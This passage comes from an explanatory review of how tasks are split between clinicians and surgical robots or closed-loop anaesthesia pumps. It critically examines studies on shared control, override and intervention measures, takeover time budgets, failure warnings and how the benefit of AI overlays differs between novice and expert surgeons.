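| Act | Surgeon moves both instruments | Surgeon moves the hook; device moves the gripper | Device moves both instruments |
| Check | Surgeon inspects the cut | Surgeon inspects the cut and watches the gripper | Surgeon watches and can stop the device; device stops if the grip slips |

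The surgeon checks the device's work in all three arrangements, but the checking differs. When the device only gives advice, the surgeon can reject a bad suggestion before anything moves. Under supervised automation, the hook may already be moving towards the liver when the surgeon notices an error, so how quickly the surgeon can take over matters. Shared control adds the risk that the gripper will shift the tissue just as the surgeon cuts it.

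### Testing an allocation on a model eye

To test a division of tasks, researchers keep the device the same, change only who does what, and compare errors, time, workload and interventions. If the device changes too, they can't tell which change caused any difference in the results.

*Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* (Marinho, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) compared four arrangements for surgery at the back of the eye. The task was to touch five painted targets inside a model eye with a needle while a second instrument provided light. Six surgeons, each with over ten years' experience of such operations, made five attempts in each of three modes: by hand, with a robot that copied the movements of both hands, and with a robot that copied only the needle hand while software moved the light. The researchers then tested the fourth arrangement,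 in which the robot worked without an operator.

| | By hand | Two-handed teleoperation | One-handed shared control | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves the needle | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon, through the robot | Robot |
| Who moves the light | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Robot | Robot |
| Median error (micrometres) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Median workload (0 to 20) | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 | Not applicable |
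| Median force on the retina (millinewtons) | 25 | 61 | 38 | 49 |
| Median time (seconds) | 46 | 72 | 75 | 257 |

Marinho and colleagues conclude that one-handed control can improve experts' accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The surgeons' three modes did not differ significantly on any measure when tested together, and error was smaller only in a follow-up comparison of one-handed control with manual work (p = 0.038). In that comparison, the surgeon both gains a robot and hands over the light. The two robotic modes differ only in how tasks are divided, and their median error was the same. The gain may therefore come from the robot rather than the division of tasks.

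The task was also too easy to show much benefit from automating the light, which surgeons said they hardly needed to move in the two-handed mode. Three surgeons worked quickly and pressed hard, and three worked slowly and gently, mostly regardless of mode, so the medians don't represent either group well. With two-handed teleoperation, for example, the median was 72 seconds, but the fast group took 33 to 40 seconds and the slow group 103 to 118.

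In a separate experiment, 12 engineering students learned the task, four in each mode. Their completion times suggested that one-handed control was easier to learn than two-handed, but the final performance predicted from their learning curves did not differ significantly between modes.

The figures for full automation need the most care. The researchers ran the robot seven times and excluded two failed runs, which they attributed to bubbles, dirt and wear in the model eye. In the remaining five runs, the published table appears to show that the needle stopped short of the retina at 8 of 25 targets. Across all seven runs, it reached the retina at 19 of 35. The abstract describes the robot's accuracy as equivalent to the surgeons', but the researchers warn against a direct comparison because the procedures differed. In an operation, a surgeon would have had to finish the failed runs, so a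 trial of how tasks are divided should count such runs as interventions instead of excluding them.

### Swapping the gripper and the cautery

*Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer simulation of a step in gallbladder surgery in which human and AI swapped roles. The task involved no cutting. A gripper had to lift the gallbladder until a target came into view, and a cautery hook had to touch the target without hitting anything else. Two AI programs, one for each instrument, had learned the task by trial and error. An expert surgeon, a surgical trainee and a medical student each used game controllers to operate each instrument in turn, while the AI operated the other.

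After practising, each team with a human succeeded in all ten of its scored attempts. The AI pair succeeded in 99.8% of 500 attempts. The collision column counts the simulation steps, each a thirtieth of a second, in which an instrument touched something it shouldn't have.

| Who controlled the instruments | Mean time (seconds) | Mean collision steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone, switching between them | 19.8 | 19.8 |
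| Trainee and student, in either role | 13.2 to 14.2 | 4.9 to 14.1 |
| Human on the cautery, AI on the gripper | 7.3 to 10.1 | 1.1 to 7.8 |
| Human on the gripper, AI on the cautery | 5.1 to 5.7 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| AI on both | 5.3 | 0.4 |

The mixed teams did best when the human controlled the gripper. In the three comparisons of opposite roles, this arrangement took 44%, 28% and 30% less time than the reverse. (The paper's text gives 55.6%, 71.9% and 72.7%, which are close to the shorter times as percentages of the longer ones.) The difference in collisions is less certain. The team that averaged 7.8 collision steps per attempt had a standard deviation of 23.4, which is consistent with nine attempts without collisions and one with 78 collision steps.

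The human contributed little that this test could measure, since the AI pair was about as fast without a human. Human judgement should matter more when something unexpected happens, but the simulation contained no bleeding or unusual anatomy. The game controllers and the difficulty of judging depth on screen also held people back, particularly when they operated the cautery, which they rated about twice as demanding as the gripper. The gap between the two arrangements might shrink with proper surgical controls.

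The fastest arrangement put the AI on the cautery, where it was less robust. During practice, it sometimes failed to recover when its human partner did something unexpected, whereas the AI on the gripper worked well with partners of different skill. Researchers scored only the attempts made after practice, so the results don't reflect this weakness. They could test for it by asking the human to pause, pull too far or let the tissue drop in some of the scored attempts.

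The choice of measure can also favour either the clinician or the device. The AI moved the cautery 21% to 34% further than people did, because its training did not penalise long paths. Surgeons often judge skill by path length, but Nagy and Haidegger consider it a poor measure for automation, since a programmer can change it without much effect on quality. They recommend measures such as success rate and accuracy instead.

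Researchers should also time the whole task. The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* describes a robot that passes the needle between instruments during stitching. The robot shortened the grasping and pulling phase by 60% but the whole task by only 20%, as we would expect if that phase took a third of the total time. None of the 32 studies in the review involved live patients. The review excluded 41 of the 96 papers read in full because they reported nothing about human factors.

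### A device that acts all the time

There is a good case for leaving continuous adjustments to a pump, as closed-loop anaesthesia does. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of pumps that support blood pressure, reports that clinicians typically take over two minutes to respond when the pressure falls.

In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) recorded how often anaesthetists intervened. They randomly assigned 52 adults having burn surgery to automatic or manual control of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. The software used an index from 0 to 100, calculated from variations in heart rhythm, in which a low number suggests that the patient needs more pain relief. It raised the infusion rate when the index was low and falling, reduced it when the index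 was high and rising, and stopped the infusion if systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg.

The software controlled only the remifentanil, and only from the start of surgery. Until then, the anaesthetist adjusted it by hand. The anaesthetist also controlled the sedative throughout and gave ephedrine if blood pressure fell too low. A reader who saw only the label "closed-loop anaesthesia" would not know that the tasks were divided this way.

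Patients in the automatic group received less remifentanil than those in the manual group (a median of 0.125 versus 0.152 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The software changed the infusion rate a median of 57 times per patient, compared with 7 under manual control, but the index was between 50 and 70 about 46% of the time in both groups.

Hureau and colleagues also report that, among patients who had episodes of abnormal blood pressure or heart rate, these took up 4.2% of the operation with the software and 19.4% without it. Such episodes occurred in 12 of 26 patients in the automatic group and 8 of 26 in the manual group, so the trial did not show that fewer patients had them with the software.

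The anaesthetist never interrupted the automatic mode in 17 of the 26 patients, interrupted it once in five and twice in four. That makes 13 interruptions, which the researchers could report in several ways:

- 35% of patients needed at least one.
- There was roughly one for every two hours of surgery, taking the median operation of 62 minutes as typical.
- There was about one for every 100 changes that the software made.

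The third version makes the software look almost independent, mainly because the software makes so many small changes. Trials of continuous devices should therefore report interventions per patient and per hour in automatic mode.

Anaesthetists interrupted the software to give an extra dose when the patient reacted to surgery, which suggests that the software responded too weakly to sudden pain. The automatic group had 21 episodes of abnormal blood pressure or heart rate, but the published results don't match these to the 13 interruptions, so readers can't tell whether anaesthetists noticed the episodes without an interruption and reasonably left the software running. The supervising anaesthetists were also investigators in the trial, and an engineer stood by in case of a malfunction. Anaesthetists who know the software less well might interrupt it more often, or fail to see when they should.

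Most closed-loop trials focus on how well the pump hits its target. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Automatic control increased the time at the intended depth of anaesthesia by 17.6%. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, tested control of three drugs together and found that anaesthesia was adequate for 87% of the operation with automatic control and 65% with manual control. An anaesthetist monitored every patient in the automatic group, but the results don't include a count of interventions. The anaesthetist and the pump therefore achieved the 87% together, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

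### Measuring who did what

Five measures describe how an allocation worked in practice. Each can mislead.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in each mode | Minutes in that mode / total minutes | Clinicians may automate the easy minutes and do the hard ones themselves |
| Override rate | Device outputs or actions that the clinician rejects, stops or reverses / all outputs or actions | A low rate may mean a good device or an inattentive clinician |
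| Correction rate | Outputs or actions that the clinician adjusts without stopping the device / all outputs or actions | Some corrections reflect taste; clinicians may skip others because correcting is awkward |
| Idle time | Minutes in which a person or device takes no action / total minutes | Someone who is doing nothing visible may be watching closely |
| Unclear responsibility | Spot checks at which staff disagree about who is in charge of a function / all spot checks | Staff may all agree and all be wrong |

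Suppose clinicians at two hospitals override a device only when it is wrong. At the first hospital, the device is wrong in 2% of its actions, and the clinicians override every error. At the second, it is wrong in 10% of its actions, and they override only a fifth of the errors. Both hospitals log an override rate of 2%, but at the second, 8% of the device's actions are wrong and go ahead anyway.

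Experts can expose the difference by reviewing a random sample of the actions clinicians allowed. In 200 such actions, they should find no errors at the first hospital and about 16 at the second. Planting errors would also reveal the difference.

Researchers also need to check idle time against what the task requires. In the gallbladder simulation, the gripper has to lift the tissue and then keep still while the cautery works, so zero idle time would indicate poor performance. For an anaesthetist supervising a pump, researchers could combine idle time with the tests of attention described earlier to distinguish quiet monitoring from distraction.

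To measure unclear responsibility, researchers can pause a simulation and ask each person separately who is controlling the drug, who is watching the blood pressure and who would respond if it fell. They should compare the answers with one another and with the device's log. With Hureau and colleagues' software, for instance, the whole team might believe that the device would treat low blood pressure, when it could only stop the remifentanil and someone had to give the ephedrine. The questions may prompt the team to sort out the confusion, so answers from the first pause are the most informative.

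### Who should judge first

A clinician can see a device's advice straight away or make a judgement first. Judging first keeps the advice from influencing the clinician's initial answer. It also gives researchers the initial answer they need to measure how often the advice misleads clinicians. But clinicians may then cling to a wrong answer because they have committed to it. Liu and colleagues pooled results from outside the operating room, where sequential hand-offs did worse, so their findings do not clearly favour judging first.

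Judging first also takes time. Suppose a device is wrong in 5% of its outputs, and judging first lowers the wrong acceptance rate from 60% to 40%. In 100 decisions, this prevents one wrong acceptance. If each judgement takes 10 seconds, the 100 judgements take nearly 17 minutes. If the wrong rejection rate also rises by 2 percentage points, clinicians will reject about two more correct outputs.

It is worth spending seventeen minutes to prevent a cut through the common bile duct, but not to prevent a slightly crooked cut through fat. It therefore makes sense for the surgeon to judge before seeing the device's overlay only at a few steps that can't be undone. Before clipping a duct, for example, the surgeon could mark the intended place on the screen and then switch on the overlay. There may be no time for this during sudden bleeding.

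A trial can randomly assign, case by case, whether clinicians judge before or after seeing the device's output. Clinicians who judge first get longer to think, so in one part of the trial, those who see the output immediately should have the same total time. Another part should let everyone work at their own pace, to measure how much time judging first would add in practice.

When a pump can change its rate every few seconds, the anaesthetist cannot judge each change separately. The closest alternative is to set limits before switching to automatic mode. Hureau and colleagues' software stopped the infusion at the same blood pressure for every patient, although an anaesthetist might want a higher limit for someone whose blood pressure is usually high.

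## Time available for the clinician to take over

Whenever a device acts by itself, a clinician may have to take over partway through, and evaluators need to find out whether the clinician would have enough time. For example, if a pump stops its infusion at a preset blood pressure, someone still has to bring the pressure back up. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medical care, notes that surgeons keep the authority to take over in an emergency even when a robot assists them.

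Takeover time runs from a takeover request, or from the onset of an unannounced failure, to the clinician's first deliberate control action. The time budget starts at the same point and ends when nobody can prevent the harm any more. If the takeover time is longer than the budget, the clinician acts too late to prevent the harm.

### From failure to safety

In an announced failure, the device detects the problem and signals the clinician to take over, perhaps with a tone. In a silent failure, the clinician has to notice the problem without an alert. Suppose a robot is stitching bowel when its needle begins to drift towards an artery, and after 9 seconds nobody can stop the needle from entering the artery. The times in this table are invented.

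| Event or measure | Announced failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure begins | 0 s | 0 s |
| Device detects it and requests a takeover | 2 s | Never |
| Surgeon notices | 3 s | 5 s |
| Surgeon makes a first deliberate control action | 5 s | 7 s |
| Surgeon understands what is wrong | 6 s | 10 s |
| Needle is safely away from the artery | 8 s | Too late |
| **Takeover time** | 3 s | 7 s |
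| **Time budget** | 7 s | 9 s |
| **Margin (budget minus takeover time)** | 4 s | 2 s |

The 2-second difference between the margins is a fairer measure of the request's value than the 4-second difference between the takeover times. The takeover time with the request excludes the 2 seconds the device took to detect the failure.

In the silent failure, the surgeon acts with 2 seconds to spare but pulls the needle the wrong way, and understands the problem only after the needle has pierced the artery. If a trial recorded only the first control action, this would count as a takeover in time.

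Researchers also have to decide what counts as a deliberate action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars and found two definitions in use. Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure it until the driver makes a conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. The surgical equivalents would be gripping the controls and moving the instrument on purpose. Gripping the controls comes sooner, so the same behaviour will produce different takeover times in trials that use different definitions.

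Even a correct action fails if the equipment doesn't respond. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a robotic operation on a live pig in which the surgeon used a pedal to connect and disconnect the controls. The pedal was used 101 times, and each change took effect within 0.2 seconds. But at one point the instrument tips stayed frozen for 3.7 minutes while the console kept sending commands normally, so the failure would not have appeared in a log of the surgeon's side alone.

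Physical recovery can also take minutes. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two gallbladder removals on live animals, during which the team had to stop five times for more than three minutes to recalibrate or reposition the robot. Trials should therefore record when the clinician understands the problem and when the patient is safe, as well as when the clinician first acts.

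### How averages hide late takeovers

Takeover times usually have a long right tail, because a few people respond much more slowly than the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is one way to describe this. Suppose a group of clinicians has a median takeover time of 4 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. These values are illustrative and don't come from surgery. The mean is

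4 × exp(0.5² / 2) ≈ 4.5 seconds

If the time budget is 8 seconds, the share of takeovers that are late is

1 − Φ(ln(8/4) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.39) ≈ 8%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. About one takeover in twelve is late, even though the budget is nearly twice the mean. For 99% of takeovers to be in time, the budget would have to be 12.8 seconds.

A second group with the same mean of 4.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.25 could be much safer, because fewer than 1% of its takeovers would exceed 8 seconds. Researchers should therefore report the share of late takeovers and the slowest times alongside the mean.

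The budget also varies, because a needle may start close to an artery in one case and far from it in another. Suppose the budgets in the first example also follow a lognormal distribution, with a median of 8 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, and are unrelated to the takeover times. The share of late takeovers then doubles to about 16%. Researchers need to compare each takeover time with the budget for that case to measure lateness properly.

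As with times to reject a wrong overlay, the average takeover time has to account for people who never respond. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, a driving study, left out the two or three participants who failed to react to each takeover request. A takeover trial should count them as late. Researchers also shouldn't rely on participants' own accounts. Most participants in this study thought they had handled the takeovers themselves, although the automation had intervened in the majority of cases.

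### Estimating the budget for one hazard

For an instrument moving towards a blood vessel, a rough estimate of the budget is

B = (d − m) / v − s

Here d is the distance from the instrument's tip to the vessel, and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. The allowance m covers both the vessel's movement as the patient breathes and errors in locating the vessel. The last term, s, is the time the system needs to carry out the clinician's command and stop the instrument.

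Suppose the tip is 20 mm from the vessel and moving at 4 mm per second, the allowance is 4 mm, and the system takes half a second to respond and stop. The clinician then has (20 − 4)/4 − 0.5 = 3.5 seconds to take over. At 8 mm per second, the clinician has 1.5 seconds. If the median takeover time is 4 seconds, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, clinicians would be late about 60% of the time at the lower speed and 97% at the higher one.

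Engineers should measure the response time s on the actual equipment. It matters most when the surgeon operates from a distance. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* tested added delays of 70 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest would use up a fifth of a 1.5-second budget.

The formula works only if the vessel's location is known. When fat or blood hides the vessel, researchers can measure the available time by experiment instead. They can repeat the same failure on a tissue model, have a skilled operator take over slightly later each time, and record the latest takeover that still prevents the injury.

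If the time available is shorter than most clinicians need to take over, a takeover request is a poor safeguard, and the device should first stop by itself. Stopping gives the surgeon more time if the device's movement is the only danger. It doesn't help if a vessel is already bleeding, and it can do harm if a gripper stops while stretching delicate tissue. Slower hazards allow other responses. For example, a warning of low blood pressure may come minutes before the pressure drops.

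### What surgical robotics has measured

Nagy and Haidegger place reaction time among the measures they most strongly recommend for automated surgical tasks. They say a good handover started by the robot requires it to recognise the problem, signal for help as early as possible and give up control safely. When the surgeon starts the handover, the robot has to yield with as little delay as possible. In 2022 they found that studies of surgical automation rarely tested handovers. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a 2025 review, lists outcomes including completion time, workload, comfort and, in one study, effective coordination during handovers.

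Two recent studies focus on recognising the problem early. In one of them, *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) used a research version of the da Vinci robot to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five versions of the same AI model each proposed a movement. How much the proposals differed was a poor predictor of whether the robot would succeed, but the change in that difference after the first step was a good one. If the difference didn't fall enough, the robot prompted a person to finish the task by remote control.

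Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials. When it requested help based on disagreement about position, 95% of the trials succeeded. It made 23 requests, 19 of them necessary, and missed two failures. A person therefore took over in more than half the trials, and the robot succeeded alone in only 15. The paper reports that the robot could still work autonomously in about 79% of trials, but this figure is 15 of the 19 trials in which it didn't need help.

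A setting that works for one task may also fail on another. In the first task, requests based on disagreement about rotation were worse, with eight unnecessary requests in the 19 trials where the robot didn't need help. In ten trials of a two-armed task, the position setting led to seven requests, only one of them necessary, while the rotation setting led to only the necessary one. These ten trials included only one real failure, so they are weak evidence that the rotation setting is better for two-armed work. Thompson and colleagues don't report how long people took to take over, but they probably had plenty of time, because the robot requested help near the start of each movement, when little could go wrong quickly.

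Clinicians may have much less time to take over when a device is inside a blood vessel. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained software to steer a catheter and guidewire through the veins that drain the brain, a route for placing a brain implant. A second program estimated the chance that the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps and warned when this reached 50%.

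In 1,000 simulated attempts, the program detected at least 99.3% of the failures in every combination of task and anatomy. It gave false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful attempts. The warnings typically came about 20 to 27 control steps before the failure, with medians equivalent to 2.9 to 3.6 seconds. With the lognormal takeover times used above, 58% to 74% of clinicians would need longer than that just to make a first control action.

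The simulation may also make the program look better than it is. An attempt that didn't reach the target ended at a time limit, and the program had data on how far each attempt had progressed. Some warnings may therefore have predicted the time limit rather than a problem in the vein.

The researchers then tried the system on 3D-printed veins, and 14 of 20 runs succeeded. The estimated risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs, often past the warning threshold. A clinician who saw a warning would have to withdraw the guidewire, perhaps needlessly, or ignore a warning that might be right.

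The robot could also pull the guidewire back automatically when the risk stayed above 80%. Robertshaw and colleagues couldn't tell whether this feature helped, because they had no matched runs with it turned off. They also didn't time a human response to the warnings. They recommend comparing an operator alone, an operator with warnings, and automatic withdrawal.

### Borrowed evidence from driving

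Most of the detailed evidence on human takeover times comes from outside medicine. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) fitted a da Vinci surgeon's console with parts of a steering wheel and connected it to a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded, 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian either stepped into the road or, in false alarms, stayed on the pavement. Half of the scenarios included an oncoming car.

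Drivers took an average of 2.82 seconds to take over in runs with a collision, usually with the kerb, and 2.70 seconds in runs without one. Takeover time and collisions were not significantly correlated. Levendovics and colleagues suggest that understanding the situation matters more than speed. Drivers scored higher on questions about the scene when they avoided a collision (3.9 against 2.8), but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078).

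The link between understanding and collisions was significant in the third and fourth scenarios, taken separately (p = 0.019 and 0.033). A strict correction for testing four scenarios would require a p-value below 0.0125, so neither result is strong. Drivers had also become more familiar with the task by then. The study provides better support for the claim that a fast first action doesn't guarantee a good outcome than for the claim that understanding does.

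In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had twenty people watch the road while supervising a simulated car on a bend. The car's steering sometimes began to drift without warning. For each extra second the drivers had before the car would leave the lane, they took 0.64 seconds longer to respond, so their margin grew by only 0.36 seconds.

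In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, people also took longer to take over when they had more time. They took an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Takeover time therefore depends on the time available, and researchers shouldn't assume that a takeover time measured when people had plenty of time applies in an emergency.

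About 61% of the variation in the margin was between attempts by the same driver, and 35% was between drivers. If surgeons vary in the same way, choosing those with the best average takeover times would not prevent all late takeovers. A listening task reduced the drivers' margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their responses more variable. Drivers left the road nine times after taking over. Mole and colleagues estimate that with one more second of delay, more than 75% of failures on two example bends would end with the car outside the lane.

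The suggested time budgets in Liang and colleagues' review range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the budget was on average 6 seconds longer than that. They warn that a budget can also be too long, because a driver who sees no danger yet may take the request for a false alarm. The 6-second figure is only a rough guide, because it depends partly on which budgets researchers tested. Of the 11 studies in the review's table of suggested budgets, eight recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one.

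Surgical researchers can borrow methods and general patterns from research on driving. In surgery too, takeover times are likely to be skewed, other tasks are likely to delay some responses, and people may act in time and still fail. The specific times measured in driving do not apply to surgery, and they vary widely even within driving. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds in reports from car manufacturers and 2.72 seconds across published studies.

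Surgery differs from driving in ways that could make takeovers faster or slower. A surgeon at a console may already have both hands on the controls, while an anaesthetist may be drawing up a drug with their back to the pump. A driver can often reduce the danger by braking, but a surgeon who stops may be left with a bleeding vessel or a half-finished stitch. The surgeon may also need to work out which tissue lies hidden behind an instrument. Although the other study used a surgical console, Mole and colleagues' experiment is probably the closer match for robots that need continuous supervision (level 2 autonomy), because its drivers were watching the task when the automation failed.

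### Testing what the clinician understands

To find out whether clinicians have regained situation awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation at the handover, hide the screen and ask questions. The situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT) is the best-known version. Its questions can cover each part of situation awareness separately. If a robot hands over halfway through a stitch, the researchers might ask:

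- Where is the tip of the needle? (perception)
- Is the gripper still holding the tissue under tension? (understanding)
- What will happen if the gripper opens now? (anticipation)

The score is the share of questions the clinician answers correctly, reported separately for each part. The questions should cover only what the clinician needs to know to act safely. Levendovics and colleagues asked drivers the colour of the pedestrian's trousers, which 40% remembered, but a driver does not need to know this to avoid a pedestrian. They also asked the questions after each scenario, so forgetting could have lowered the scores.

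Freezing a run gives clinicians extra time to think, so researchers should freeze a random selection of runs and exclude them when calculating takeover times and injuries. Freezing some runs at the takeover request and others 5 or 10 seconds later would show how quickly clinicians regain their understanding.

An easier method is the situational awareness rating technique (SART), in which people rate their own understanding after the task. These ratings reflect confidence as much as awareness, and knowing the outcome can change them. Drivers in the da Vinci console study rated their reactions at 3.35 out of 5 when they had avoided a collision and 1.93 when they hadn't, although their reaction times were similar. A surgeon who avoided an injury by luck might likewise report having understood everything.

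The third approach is to infer awareness from performance, such as whether the clinician chose the right action and how much margin remained. Performance matters most for the patient, but a clinician can do the right thing by reflex. If every alarm in the trial were real, a clinician who pressed the stop pedal at every alarm would appear to have excellent awareness. Using all three measures together makes such cases easier to spot. A clinician who performs well but answers the questions badly may fail when the next problem needs a different response.

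### Varying the conditions

A takeover test needs unpredictable failures, because people who know when to expect one will be ready for it. Mole and colleagues repeated four failures six times each, which showed how much each person varied. They mixed these with 24 others that appeared only once, at different times and with different severities, which made it harder to learn a pattern. A surgical test could introduce failures after one minute and after 40, near a vessel and far from one, with and without an alert. It should also include runs in which nothing goes wrong.

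Researchers should decide before a trial when each failure starts, and keep the data from people who step in before that point. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of robots outside surgery, timed interventions from a preset point and found that experienced users stepped in later than novices. An intervention before that point may be unnecessary, so trials should count it separately, not as an exceptionally fast takeover.

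Trials also need to vary the reliability of the warnings. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of attempts, and a program detects every failure but also gives a false alarm in 6.7% of successful attempts, the highest rate in Robertshaw and colleagues' simulations. In 1,000 attempts, clinicians would see 10 real warnings and about 66 false ones, so only 13% of the warnings would be real. A trial in which every warning is real would be poor evidence of how clinicians would respond after weeks of mostly false warnings.

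Researchers could give one group of clinicians warnings that are right 90% of the time and another group warnings that are right 15% of the time. Both groups should also face a few failures that the device misses. Clinicians with the more reliable warnings may respond faster to an alarm but, because of automation bias, take longer to notice a failure that triggers no alarm.

The clinician's other tasks should resemble real work. A surgeon could answer a colleague's question during some device failures and have no other task during others. An anaesthetist could be treating a fall in blood pressure when the pump controlling the sedative fails. Randomly assigning these tasks to the failures would show how much each one delays the takeover.

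As in the tests of attention, researchers should report each clinician's first failure separately from later ones. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers facing an unpredictable takeover request respond about a second slower than those who have already experienced one. But a trial that uses only first failures needs many clinicians. If 4 of 50 clinicians take over late, the 95% confidence interval for the share of late takeovers is about 3% to 19%. If 32 of 400 do, it is about 6% to 11%. Testing the same 50 clinicians eight times each would narrow the interval less, because the results would be clustered by clinician.

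## Results for novices and experts

Experience changes how people use a device. In the robot supervision study above, experienced users stepped in later than novices. Yet researchers often report one average for all participants, which can show a benefit even if the device makes some clinicians perform worse.

Suppose an overlay raises novices' recognition of an artery from 50% to 70% and lowers experts' from 85% to 80%. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average rises from 67.5% to 75%. If four in five participants were experts, the average would not change.

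### Measuring the difference between groups

The interaction between device and experience is the device's effect in novices minus its effect in experts:

interaction = (novices with device − novices without) − (experts with device − experts without)

In the example, the interaction is 20 − (−5) = 25 percentage points. If it were zero, both groups would have gained or lost the same amount.

Researchers sometimes skip this calculation and conclude that a device helps only novices because they found a significant benefit in novices but not in experts. A trial with too few experts can produce this result even when the device helps both groups equally. Suppose an overlay raises recognition from 50% to 65% in both groups, and each arm of the trial contains 200 novices and 40 experts. The improvement is significant for novices (p = 0.002) but not for experts (p = 0.17).

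The interaction between experience and AI assistance also depends on the scale. If novices improve from 50% to 70% correct and experts from 90% to 96%, novices gain 14 percentage points more, but experts have a slightly larger increase in odds (an odds ratio of 2.7, compared with 2.3 for novices). Percentage points are usually easier to relate to patients, because they give the number of extra correct decisions per hundred.

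### Real injuries to the ureter and pancreas

*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* reports a randomised trial with 150 surgeons, 53 of whom held a Japanese certificate of technical skill in keyhole surgery. The trial used five clips of real bowel operations, each two to three minutes long. In Video A, the operating surgeon burned a ureter during a routine cancer operation, and nobody noticed until two days later. In Video C, the surgeon injured a ureter during a difficult rectal operation and recognised the injury before the operation ended. In Video D, the surgeon injured the pancreas, and doctors discovered the injury only when fluid leaked from the pancreas afterwards. Videos B and E showed similar operations without injuries.

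The researchers divided the surgeons by whether they had led at least 30 keyhole or robotic bowel operations, then randomly assigned them within each group to the overlay or to plain video. Everyone watched each clip once, in random order, without rewinding. They knew some clips contained no injury. When they thought an injury had happened, they paused the clip and chose the type of injury from a list. They could also report an injury at the end. Three certified surgeons had agreed beforehand on the 10-to-18-second window in which each injury took place.

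| Video | Correct with overlay | Correct with plain video | Difference in points (95% CI) | Recognised while it was happening (overlay, plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ureter, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 17.3 (2.9 to 31.8) | 20.0%, 5.3% |
| C: ureter, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 22.7 (7.4 to 37.9) | 18.7%, 4.0% |
| D: pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 6.7 (−7.4 to 20.8) | 32.0%, 32.0% |
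| B: no injury | 88.0% | 90.7% | −2.7 (not significant) | Not applicable |
| E: no injury | 88.0% | 80.0% | 8.0 (not significant) | Not applicable |

The overlay helped surgeons recognise both ureteral injuries without a significant rise in false alarms. But 60% of surgeons with the overlay missed the injury in Video A, and half of those who recognised it did so outside the 10 seconds in which it happened, perhaps after urine began to leak. The study tested only two injuries, each from a single patient, so even with 150 surgeons it can't show how the overlay would perform on other injuries. One author works for the overlay's maker but took no part in the statistical analysis.

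The next table shows the overlay's effect by certification. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts, and the p-values come from the researchers' own test, which compares odds.

| Video | Effect in non-certified surgeons (points) | Effect in certified surgeons (points) | Interaction (95% CI) | p for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +24 | +7 | 17 (−11 to 45) | 0.498 |
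| C | +30 | +10 | 20 (−12 to 52) | 0.220 |
| D | +18 | −14 | 32 (4 to 60) | 0.035 |

For both ureteral injuries, the benefit was statistically significant among non-certified surgeons but not among certified ones. These results do not show that certified surgeons gained less, because both interactions are compatible with no difference between the groups.

Video D is the only case in which the average may hide opposite effects. With the overlay, non-certified surgeons recognised the pancreatic injury more often (81.3% against 63.3%) and certified surgeons less often (70.4% against 84.6%). The fall among certified surgeons was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 36 percentage points to a gain of 8. The interaction was significant, but it was one of three the researchers tested. Even with no real interactions, three independent tests would have a 14% chance of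 producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

### Do overlays distract experts?

The researchers suggest that an overlay may occasionally distract experienced surgeons or disrupt how they search an image, though they call this speculative. However, certified surgeons recognised slightly more ureteral injuries with the overlay, which suggests that highlighting does not generally distract experts.

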